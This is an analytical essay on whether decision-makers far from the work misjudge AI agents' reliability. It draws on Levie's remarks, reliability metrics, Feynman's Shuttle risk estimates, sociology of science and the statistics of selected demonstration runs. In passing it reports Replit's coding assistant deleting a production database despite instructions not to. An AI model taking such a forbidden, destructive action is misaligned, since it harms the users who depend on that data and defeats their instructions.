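# How distance from the work distorts decision-makers' judgments of AI system reliability

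## The claim about distant decision-makers and the terms needed to test it

AI agents are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as researching and drafting a contract, with little human input. In many organizations, one group decides where agents may be used, and another checks and fixes their output. Executives, officials and heads of laboratories often decide after seeing demonstrations, test scores and summaries, while engineers, lawyers and analysts see the output itself, including its errors. If the decision-makers overestimate an agent's reliability, they may remove human checks too early or assign the agent work it will do badly. If they underestimate its reliability, the organization goes without a useful tool.

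Aaron Levie, co-founder and chief executive of the content-management company Box, argued in a post on X on 24 May 2026 that chief executives are especially likely to overestimate AI. *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from "AI psychosis"* (Angelo, 2026) quotes his explanation that CEOs are prone to "AI psychosis" because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work" that makes AI valuable. In his view, when they try the tools, they see "the happy path results" and overlook "the next 10 or 20 things" that have to happen before agents give lasting results. The happy path is a programmer's term for the run in which nothing goes wrong.

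Levie's examples came from software and law. According to TechSpot (2026), he said an executive can build an impressive prototype with AI and never have to review the code before it ships. Someone else has to fix the bugs and, it-daily (2026) adds, find where the code relies on software libraries that the model made up. An executive can also generate a contract without checking its terms before it goes to the other party, or connecting it to the company's past contracts. Levie advised other leaders to use AI "a *ton*", until they appreciate both the benefits and the work that agents still require.

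Levie explained the claim at more length in a CXOTalk interview, *Box CEO Aaron Levie*. He said a CEO is further from the real work of a company than anyone except perhaps the board. He described going through the state himself, believing for perhaps a couple of weeks that AI would automate everything, and said the feeling comes back when a strong new model appears. He stopped believing it when he saw the errors AI made. In one example he gave, an agent pulled the wrong data for a report, which would have led him to "exactly the wrong conclusion" had he not reviewed it.

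Levie belongs to the group he criticizes, and he sells the kind of product he is writing about. In its results for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, Box (2026) announced Box Agent, which searches and analyzes company files, and Box Automate, which routes work among people, agents and business systems. By December, Wheatley (2026) was crediting agents with the company's strong quarter in *Momentum in agentic AI powers Box to a comfortable earnings and revenue beat*. Levie also invests in start-ups, including AI companies. His warning carries some weight because a seller of agents has little to gain from criticizing them. But Box also sells the permissions, security and workflow controls that surround agents, so the message that agents need a great deal of surrounding work suits its business too. The evidence in the post and the interview comes from his own experience and what he has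 seen of his peers.

He also described the opposite mistake. He told CXOTalk that when companies report poor returns from agents, it is often because they have not pushed the agents hard enough. He advised them to retry a failed project after six months because the models improve quickly.

The "last mile" includes two kinds of work. One is repair, such as fixing a bug or replacing a clause that creates a legal risk. The other would remain even if the agent never erred, such as linking a new contract to the older ones. An executive who forgets the linking work will overestimate how much labor the agent saves, but may still judge accurately how often its drafts are sound. Levie's argument covers both overestimating the labor saved and misjudging how often drafts are sound, but only the second is a misjudgment of reliability.

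### Agents, capability and reliability

Definitions of an agent differ mainly in how much human involvement they allow. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe an AI that plans towards goals, works through tasks of several steps and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalog of deployed systems, allows more involvement. The system must do most tasks independently, choose its own tools and have write access to a computer, but it may rely on a person for critical decisions. This matters when judging reliability, because the person making those decisions will also catch some of the errors. At their core, both definitions describe a system that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little or no human input between steps. An agent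 told to renew a supplier's contract might find the old agreement, draft new terms, save the file and email it. A chatbot that only answers questions about the contract is not an agent.

Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time. An agent that has produced one sound contract in ten attempts has shown the capability to draft contracts, but someone would still need to review each one before it was sent. Reliability means how consistently and predictably the system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took this broad sense from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. They divide it into consistency (the same behavior under the same conditions), robustness (stable performance when the wording of a request or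 the format of the data changes), predictability (the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety (limited harm when it fails). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use a narrower definition, consistent performance under the conditions for which the system was designed. A company that uses an agent on messier data than its designers planned for needs the broader definition.

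Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistent outcomes shows why an average score can mislead. They run an agent several times on each task, compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and average the result over all tasks. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the other half. Its *p* is 1 or 0 on every task, so its consistency is 1. A second agent succeeds half the time on every task, so its *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. Both have a success rate of 50%. A manager could deploy the first agent on only the tasks it handles, but someone would need to check every piece of the second agent's work. An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so a high score alone is not a reason to use an agent.

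A success rate also does not measure how severe failures are. A formatting slip and a deleted database each count as one failure. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

Capabilities are also "jagged", to use the *International AI Safety Report*'s term: a leading system may excel at a difficult task and fail at one that looks easier. People ordinarily assume that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one. That inference is unsafe with AI agents, and a decision-maker who has watched a demonstration of a hard task could easily make it.

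### Ways of trusting too much or too little

Calibration is agreement between the success rate a person or system expects and the actual rate. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each task in a set an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. Rabanser and colleagues apply the idea to an agent's stated confidence, but it applies equally to an executive's expectations. An executive who expects nine in ten contracts to be usable, when six in ten are, overestimates by 30 percentage points. Calibration does not guarantee that a person can tell good output from bad. A manager who assigns every draft an 80% chance of being good can be perfectly calibrated without knowing which fifth of the drafts to reject. Rabanser and colleagues measure this ability separately and call it discrimination.

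Automation bias means following automated advice when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a lawyer shows automation bias by approving a contract with no limit on liability because the agent's review listed no concerns. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They examine incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, with Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and in Army and Navy air defense. Pilots and air-defense crews are close to the work, so closeness does not fully protect people from automation bias.

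Complacency means checking a system's output less than its error rate warrants. If one draft in ten contains a harmful term and the reviewer, after a good month, reads only one in fifty, the reviewer is complacent even if every draft they read is fine.

Algorithm aversion is the reverse failure, rejecting automated advice that is better than the alternative. A lawyer shows it by redrafting every contract by hand and introducing more errors than the agent would have made. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports that participants who believed they outperformed the AI tended to depart further from its scores, with a modest correlation of 0.34. Departing from an AI's advice is a mistake only when the advice is better than the person's own judgment, so an observer must measure both to diagnose aversion.

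Calibration describes a belief, and the other three terms describe behavior, which doesn't always follow from belief. For example, a reviewer may know the error rate exactly and still skip the checks because the deadline is in an hour. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the usual link between belief and behavior mathematically. In the model, a worker decides how much to delegate based on a believed probability of success, which may differ from the true one. Overestimating this probability can lead the worker to rely on the AI too much, while underestimating it prevents some harmful delegation but also makes the worker miss out on gains. The model shows how misjudgment would affect a worker who acts on it, but not how common misjudgment is.

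### Four meanings of distance

Distance from the work means how far a person is from producing, checking and repairing the output. The term covers at least four conditions, which distort judgment in different ways.

One form of distance from the work is seeing selected output. A vendor chooses which run to show, or a subordinate forwards the best three results. The decision-maker then sees a sample biased towards success and can't correct for the bias without knowing how many runs the presenter discarded.

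Distant decision-makers may also see few runs of a system. Three unselected attempts can all succeed or all fail by luck, so a small sample can make the system look more or less reliable than it is. Angelo reports a 2025 survey by the AI firm Rev in which heavy users ran into three times as many hallucinations (false information that a system presents as fact) as lighter users. Heavy users would see more hallucinations even if the error rate were the same, but they have at least experienced the failures.

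A person can also be distant by not doing the checking and repair. Such a person may know the error rate and still misjudge how much work it implies. Suppose a system is "95% correct" because five contracts in a hundred contain a serious fault, and that reading a contract carefully takes 40 minutes. Since nobody knows in advance which five are faulty, someone has to read all hundred, which takes about 67 hours.

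The last condition is that the viewer does not know the field well enough to spot errors. If 70% of an agent's drafts are sound and the viewer notices only half of the faulty ones, the agent will appear to succeed 85% of the time. Viewing more drafts does not help, because the viewer keeps counting the unnoticed faulty ones as successes.

These conditions need not occur together. Here are five hypothetical people around the same contract-drafting agent:

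| Person | Sees ordinary output | Sees many runs | Bears the cost of checking and repair | Can spot errors in contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO at a vendor's demonstration | No | No | No | Usually not |
| CEO who uses the agent every day | Yes | Yes | Only for personal work | Usually not |
| Clerk who files the finished drafts | Yes | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Senior lawyer who handles drafts that others have flagged | No, mostly failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
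| Risk officer with a monthly dashboard | No, only totals | Yes, as counts | No | Varies |

The senior lawyer is a practitioner but still sees only a selected sample of the agent's drafts. If the agent fails on one draft in twenty and the lawyer reads only drafts that colleagues have flagged, nearly every draft the lawyer reads will be bad. Selection can therefore make a practitioner too pessimistic, just as it can make an executive too optimistic.

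Levie's remedy addresses some of the four conditions better than others. An executive who uses AI "a ton" will see many runs that no presenter selected, and will do some of the repair work. But heavy use helps least where errors are hardest to see, as when the executive cannot recognize a bad contract. Levie says in the CXOTalk interview that engineers can rerun their tests to see whether new code broke anything, but nobody can compute whether a contract is correct.

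### What a full test requires

To find out whether distant decision-makers misjudge reliability more than practitioners do, a researcher needs three quantities for the same tasks: the decision-maker's estimate of how often the agent succeeds, the practitioner's estimate, and the measured rate. The gap between the two estimates is the easiest part to collect, and surveys that compare executives with employees usually stop there. It cannot show who is wrong. Suppose the executive expects 90% success and the practitioner expects 60%:

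| Measured success | Executive's error | Practitioner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 points too high | None |
| 75% | 15 points too high | 15 points too low |
| 90% | None | 30 points too low |
| 95% | 5 points too low | 35 points too low |

The two people disagree by 30 points in every row. Levie's claim is true in the top row, but the practitioner makes the larger error in the bottom two.

Practitioners do make such errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people inferring an AI's ability from limited interaction, and says they risk underestimating it where AI is relatively new and practitioners remain skeptical. Practitioners can also be too optimistic. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues of experienced open-source developers doing their own work with the AI tools of that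 time. The developers predicted that the tools would speed them up by 24%, and afterward still believed they had gained about 20%, but the study measured a 19% slowdown. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI on 33% of tasks and used it on 47%, with no evidence that it saved them time or effort. Both results concern speed and habits of use, so they do not measure how well practitioners judge an agent's success rate, but they do show that a practitioner's opinion cannot replace the measurement.

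A benchmark score, the result of a standardized test, cannot serve as the measure of an agent's reliability. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues point to consistent gaps between agents' benchmark performance and their reliability on real tasks. Practitioners and decision-makers also have to judge the same version of the agent, under the same supervision and by the same standard of success. Otherwise a lawyer who last tried an agent in the spring and an executive who tried its successor in the autumn may disagree and both be right. Where no automatic test exists, as with contracts, the people qualified to grade the output are themselves practitioners, so a careful study would use graders who have never worked with the agent and who do not know either group's estimates.

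Even a result in the top row would not show what caused it. Chief executives differ from their staff in temperament, incentives and information as well as in distance, and optimistic people may be more likely to become chief executives. To isolate the effect of distance, a researcher would have to vary it while holding the other factors steady, for instance by asking the same executives to estimate an agent's reliability before and after they spend a month checking and repairing its work. Levie's story of his own first weeks also compares before and after, but he gave no estimate at either point, and nobody measured the agent's reliability.

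## Sociological accounts of distance and confidence

Long before AI agents existed, sociologists of science asked why people far from a piece of technical work are often surer of it than the people who do it. They studied physics laboratories, nuclear missiles and climate models. Their work bears on the link Levie draws between distance and confidence, but less on whether the confident people are wrong, because in most of these cases nobody could measure the truth. The Space Shuttle is an exception because its reliability could be measured over thirty years of flights.

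### How doubts drop out of a result

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began studying gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for a pattern that he and his colleagues found in science. The further a person is from the scientific work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks. Distance in time has the same effect. Historians who go back to classic experiments find that few were as simple and clear as they look now.

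Collins's explanation starts from tacit knowledge, which is skill that people pick up by working with others and cannot fully write down. In an interview with The New Atlantis, he recalls finding that scientists could repeat an experiment only if someone passed this skill on in person, much as people become fluent in a language. If a second laboratory tries the experiment and gets a different answer, either the first result was false or the second team lacked the skill. Scientists usually judge an experiment competent if it gives the right answer, but here the two teams disagree about what the right answer is. Collins calls this circle the experimenter's regress.

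People in the laboratory know about these problems because they deal with them every day. They remember the run they threw out and the instrument they had to adjust. Even if nobody lies or hides a failure, their published paper has room for only some of this, a summary has room for less, and a headline gives only the result.

The same thing can happen to a report about an agent. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to renew a supplier's contract, rewrites the instructions three times, and restarts the agent after it opens the wrong file. The engineer's manager hears that the agent renewed the contract after some adjustments, and the chief executive hears that the agent renews contracts. The retelling left out the engineer's work. This differs from a vendor showing only its best run, because here there was only one run and everyone reported it.

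Collins's phrase applies to harsh judgments as well as favorable ones. An executive who hears only that an agent deleted a database may dismiss agents as firmly as another executive embraces them after a demonstration. So distance alone could explain why executives hold strong views about AI, but not why those views would lean towards optimism, as Levie claims they do.

### The certainty trough

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, added commitment as a factor in the explanation. He developed the idea in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance, and returned to it in a chapter, *The Certainty Trough* (1998). In the chapter, he considers it too simple to expect, as people commonly do, that those closest to a technology trust it most while those who know nothing about it fear it.

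His alternative is a curve that plots how uncertain people are about knowledge of the technology against their distance from the place where people produce it. Uncertainty starts high, because the people who produce the knowledge are aware of its weak points. It falls to its lowest point, the "trough", among managers and others who are committed to the technology and use the knowledge without producing it, so their confidence is highest. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders, such as opponents of the program or supporters of a rival technology.

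The missile case concerned how close a warhead would land to its target. No country has fired its missiles along the routes they would take in a nuclear war, so engineers had to estimate wartime accuracy from calculations and test flights along other routes. The engineers knew what they had assumed in making these estimates, but the officials and military planners who supported the missiles received a figure and planned with it.

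Some outsiders rejected the figure. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post about a related article by MacKenzie, gives the example of Barry Goldwater, who made doubts about missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign. A student paper published by MIT OpenCourseWare quotes MacKenzie's list of the causes that such doubts served: keeping bombers with crews, canceling the MX missile, guiding missiles by radio, and building larger warheads, which can destroy a target from further away. Some of these people wanted a stronger nuclear force and others a more restrained one. Because the doubts supported their policies whatever they knew about guidance, an outsider can be as doubtful as an engineer without knowing any of the engineer's reasons.

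MacKenzie gathered much of his evidence by interviewing people who worked on nuclear weapons. He explained in *STS and its Challenging Obligations* (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018) that secrecy laws with harsh penalties bound these people and that they took care not to break them, so they may have had doubts they could not describe. He also felt it would be unethical to accept their hospitality and then denounce them in print, and another scholar criticized the book's tone for that reason. The curve is a sketch with no measured values on either axis. Nobody knows how accurate the missiles would have been in a war, so the case cannot show whether the people who were more certain were right.

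The word "user" can cause confusion when this curve is applied to AI. MacKenzie's users are people who use *knowledge about* the technology, such as a general who plans around an accuracy figure. An executive who budgets around a 95% success rate is a user in this sense. A lawyer who reads an agent's drafts all day uses the agent, but also produces knowledge about its reliability by finding its errors, so belongs near the high left end of the curve. If "user" meant anyone who operates the agent, the curve would make practitioners the most confident group, which is the opposite of Levie's claim.

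### Estimates of the Space Shuttle's risk

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* and its seven astronauts in January 1986. His appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, compared estimates of the chance that a flight would end in the loss of the vehicle and its crew. Working engineers gave figures of roughly 1 in 100, and management gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

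Earlier rocket flights were already evidence against the lower figure. The range safety official had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care with parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

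Both estimates can be compared with the Shuttle's final record. NASA's *Space Shuttle Era Facts* lists 135 flights and two losses, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about 1 loss in every 68 flights.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of at least two losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (working engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | About 1 in 1.1 million |

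Two losses are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 20, but even the lower end is roughly 180 times management's figure. Hindsight is a more serious worry, because Feynman interviewed the engineers after the accident, which may have raised their estimates. *Challenger*'s last flight was the program's 25th, and counting only the 110 flights after it excludes the accident the engineers already knew about. One of those 110 flights was lost, which is still close to the engineers' figure, although NASA had by then redesigned the boosters.

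"Engineers against managers" is too simple a summary of the case, however. Feynman also collected estimates of the risk from the Shuttle's main engines alone:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
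| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Management was again the most optimistic. But the manufacturer's engineers, who were closest to the engines, put the risk about 33 times lower than Marshall's engineers did. Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in 250,000 seconds, with only three of the failures in the second half, and he guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At about 500 seconds per mission, that is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, not counting problems that engineers knew about but had not solved. The flight record doesn't show who was right about the engines. No Shuttle was lost to a main engine failure, but even if the risk had been 1 in 300 per flight, there would have been a 64% chance of no failures in 135 flights.

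Feynman offered two explanations for management's figure. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, which would imply an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their own engineers. Distance distorted judgment only in the second case, because in the first, managers may have known the risk and reported a different number. Similarly, when an AI company's chief executive praises agents to investors, the statement may not match the executive's belief.

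Feynman's account of the booster seals shows how officials could treat a warning as reassurance. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a "safety factor of three". But the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Feynman took the erosion as a sign of a problem that nobody fully understood, and he argued that its depth on one flight gave no assurance about the next.

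Feynman was much more favorable about the Shuttle's flight software. A separate team tested it as a customer looking for faults would, and had found unexpected errors only about six times in all the years of programming and changes. Managers had recently suggested cutting these expensive tests because they seemed unnecessary so late in the program. Feynman opposed the cuts because even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another. A manager who sees only the good results can easily overlook how much they depend on the testing.

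### When producers are taken in

The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's curve in *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), a study of scientists who build and use general circulation models. These are computer models that project how human emissions may change the climate. Lahsen interviewed modelers and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with, and spent time among them as they worked. She objected to the assumption that the producers of a technology are always the best judges of its accuracy. She found that some users were better than the modelers at identifying a model's shortcomings.

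Lahsen's examples include meteorologists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, most of whom had trained in analyzing large-scale weather patterns. In passages quoted by Climate Audit's *Truth Machines* (2006), they complain that the modelers have a "fortress mentality", and one says that outside ideas cannot get in. She also describes modelers joking about a "dream button" that would blow up a satellite when its data didn't match their model.

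Climate Audit is a blog critical of mainstream climate research, and it chose passages that suited its case. The joke is weak evidence because, as one reader replied on the blog, people who joke about destroying inconvenient data may be admitting their uncertainty. Isaac Held, a climate modeler, also replied there that some of his colleagues oversell their work and others are too critical of it, but that most spend the bulk of their time comparing models with observations. Later fieldwork also found more doubt among people close to the models. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land*, which draws on conversations in 2019, reports that even those who work closely with climate models recognize that the models are likely to be wrong. Lahsen's evidence shows that producers can be misled by their models, but not that they usually are.

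The meteorologists had an advantage because they knew the weather the model was meant to reproduce, while the modelers knew how the model worked. A similar division of knowledge exists with an agent that drafts contracts. Its developers may know why it tends to lose track of long documents, yet miss an unenforceable clause that a lawyer would notice without knowing anything about how the agent works.

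This does not make distance an advantage. The critics Lahsen studied were further from model building than the modelers were, but they had relevant training and many of them wanted to test the models. In a 2002 paper, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans took a compatible view, arguing that technical expertise extends beyond formally accredited scientists and asking how far. Collins told Physics Today that people outside an expert community should have less say unless they have something special to offer, such as a narrow body of experience. The meteorologists had such experience, which a chief executive does not gain from watching two demonstrations.

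Lahsen also doubted that anyone could sort people neatly into producers and users. Several groups contribute to a climate model, so a scientist who builds one part relies on colleagues for the rest. The work of building a commercial AI agent is at least as divided. One company trains the underlying language model, another builds the software that lets the model use tools, and the customer's engineers write the agent's instructions and connect it to company files. Those engineers produce the finished system, but they depend on the first company's account of what its model can do. They could be rightly wary of the connections they built and too trusting of the model.

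### Predictions for people judging AI

None of these three scholars was writing about AI agents in these works. Applied to them, their accounts lead to different expectations:

| Group | Collins | MacKenzie | Lahsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives committed to AI | Hold firm views, for or against | Most confident that it works | Depends on their stake in it and what they can check |
| Engineers who build agents | Least certain | Uncertain, and the best judges | May miss faults in their own system |
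| Daily users | Less certain than executives | Uncertain if they check the output, confident if they rely on others' figures | Sometimes the best judges, if they know the field |
| The public | Hold firm views, for or against | Doubtful | Varies |

Collins and MacKenzie seem to disagree about the public, partly because "uncertain" can mean two things. A person who is sure that agents are useless has no confidence in the technology but complete confidence in that opinion. MacKenzie's curve would count this person as a doubter, while Collins would see an outsider who is too certain. A survey that measures only trust in AI cannot separate these two kinds of confidence. Researchers would have to ask both how often people expect an agent to succeed and how sure they are of that estimate. A survey experiment on people with different levels of AI background found a curve similar to MacKenzie's.

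The accounts also predict different patterns among executives who are equally far from the work. If Collins is right, some should greatly overestimate the reliability of agents and others should greatly underestimate it. If MacKenzie is right, estimates should be high among executives who have committed to agents and lower among those who have not. His account also implies that an executive could become more confident in agents after signing a large contract for them, without having seen any more of their output.

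## What a few successful runs can show

Even an executive with no commitment to AI agents could overestimate them after watching a demonstration, because a few successful runs are weak evidence of reliability. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of runs, the length of the tasks and, above all, how the presenter chose what to show.

### Small samples

Suppose an agent gets one contract renewal in ten wrong, and an executive watches five runs chosen at random. The probability that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the executive is more likely than not to see no errors.

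Statisticians also work backward from a perfect record to the failure rates it rules out. Carter and Woolson (2004) do this in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. If the failure rate is *f*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). If the true failure rate were any higher, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. For more than about 30 runs, the bound is close to 3/*n*.

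| Runs, all successful | Chance of this record if the agent fails one run in ten | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 45% |
| 10 | 35% | 26% |
| 30 | 4% | 10% |
| 100 | Less than 0.01% | 3% |
| 300 | Practically zero | 1% |

Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm. Similarly, an agent that completes ten runs without an error could still be mishandling a quarter of its contracts. Decision-makers won't watch 300 runs at a demonstration, but a team that uses the agent every day may see that many in a few weeks.

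Small samples alone do not make viewers too optimistic on average. If 100 companies each watch five unselected runs of this agent, about 59 see no failures and the other 41 see a failure rate of at least 20%, which is too high, so the average across all 100 is right. But if the companies that saw no failures are more likely to buy, most of the executives who end up with the agent will have seen a sample that made it look more reliable than it is.

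Comparing agents takes even more runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and concluded that a reported improvement of two or three percentage points may be noise. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a few attempts are enough to find one good output, but ranking agents takes tens of runs.

### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

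Researchers summarize repeated runs with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* runs fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Pass^k is *p*ᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, pass@5 is 99% and pass^5 is 8%.

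Pass@k suits work that is easy to check. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to measure Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. One version solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems in a single attempt. When the researchers generated 100 attempts at each problem and kept one that passed the tests, it solved 77.5%. When they instead kept the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, it solved 44.5%. Most of the gain came from knowing which attempts had worked. A lawyer with 100 draft contracts would have to read them to learn what a programmer can learn by running good tests.

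*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where one success among several failures is little use. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs, drawn from the recorded runs, that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) uses the example of an agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten. There are 45 ways to pick eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, while the estimate of pass@8 is 100%. *AgentWorld* describes the difference between the two estimates as the gap between "works in a demo" and "works in production".

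The gap is real, but ten runs are too few to measure it. One more success would have raised the estimate of pass^8 from 2.2% to 20%, and two more would have raised it to 100%. If the agent's true success rate were 80% on every run, its chance of serving eight customers in a row correctly would be 17%.

### Long tasks

A demonstration may also use a shorter task than the agent will face at work. If each step independently succeeds with probability *p* and a single error ruins the task, the agent completes a *t*-step task with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99% per step, it completes a 5-step task 95% of the time, a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time.

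Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that the same formula can make people underestimate progress. The number of steps an agent can complete with success rate *s* is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is its success rate per step and ln is the natural logarithm. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and raising that rate to 99.9% increases the number to 693. An executive who watched both versions do a five-step task would hardly notice the difference.

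### When independence fails

All these formulas assume that runs, or steps, are independent. Gupta (2025) notes in *ReliabilityBench* that pass^k often departs from *p*ᵏ. In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on about 61% of single runs at retail tasks. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times out of eight only 2% of the time, but the measured figure was about 25%. Runs of the same task tend to agree because some tasks are consistently easy for the agent and others are consistently hard. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) cites an analysis of tests by METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

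A viewer therefore learns less from five runs of one task than from one run each of five tasks. Five successful renewals of the same contract may show only that this contract is easy to renew. The bounds in the table hold only if the runs are a random sample of the work the agent will do.

Steps within a task can also depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple job of keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. But Zhao found that two such models did worse on the same steps when those steps were part of a task with twice as many, partly because the longer task gave them longer lists to search. In both cases, multiplying the success rates from a short demonstration would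 overestimate success on long work. But an agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes would do better than this calculation predicts.

Researchers still disagree about how to extrapolate from one task length to another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a person would need. Doubling the length would then square the chance of success, so 80% would become 64%. Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis in which a falling risk fitted METR's data better. Zhao objects that the data cannot show that risk falls during a task. If tasks differ in their risk per minute, averaging them makes the risk appear to fall, even if it is constant or rising within every task.

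The dispute matters most for high reliability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks agents completed 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those they completed half the time. For 99% success, Ord compares two curves that fit the data about equally well, and one gives a task length 20 times shorter than the other. A company that needs 99% success therefore cannot use an agent's results at 50% to work out how long a task to give it.

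### Runs that someone selected

Suppose a vendor's agent succeeds either 95% or 60% of the time, and a viewer thinks the two rates equally likely. The vendor shows the agent succeeding on five out of five tasks. If these were random runs, an agent with a 95% success rate would produce this result with probability 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, and one with a 60% rate with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Because the viewer began with even odds, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability given new evidence) reduces to 0.774 / (0.774 + 0.078), so the viewer should now be 91% sure that the agent's success rate is 95%.

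Now suppose the vendor could try each task up to five times and show only the success. The 60% agent fails five times in a row on 1% of tasks, so it succeeds on all five tasks with probability (1 − 0.4⁵)⁵, or 95%. The 95% agent almost always succeeds on all five. Seeing the same five successes now raises the probability that the vendor has the better agent only from 50% to 51%.

| Tries allowed per task | 95% agent shows five successes | 60% agent shows five successes | Probability that it is the 95% agent |
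|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 8% | 91% |
| 2 | 99% | 42% | 70% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 72% | 58% |
| 5 | Over 99.9% | 95% | 51% |

Retrying a failed task can get the vendor a successful run when failures are random. If the agent always fails on the same 40% of tasks, the vendor can still get a successful run by replacing each failed task with a new one until the agent succeeds.

A viewer who mistakes these for ordinary runs will reason correctly from that premise to 91%, and will expect about 92% of future runs to succeed. But agents that pass this demonstration succeed on average 78% of the time. The viewer can make this error without wishful thinking or deference to machines.

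The engineer who prepared the demonstration saw the discarded runs, so the same reasoning can lead them to a different answer. The 60% agent is eight times as likely to fail on a given run as the 95% agent. If the engineer discarded one failed run, the probability that the demonstration used the 95% agent is 55%, and if they discarded three, it is 2%. A viewer would learn more from the number of discarded runs than from the five successes.

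Grünwald and Halpern's *Updating Probabilities* explains the general principle with the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching wins two times in three, rather than half the time as it may seem, because the host would never have opened the door with the car. To judge the odds correctly, the contestant must consider the host's rule for choosing a door as well as what was behind it. Someone watching a demonstration likewise needs to know how the presenter chose which runs to show, and usually doesn't.

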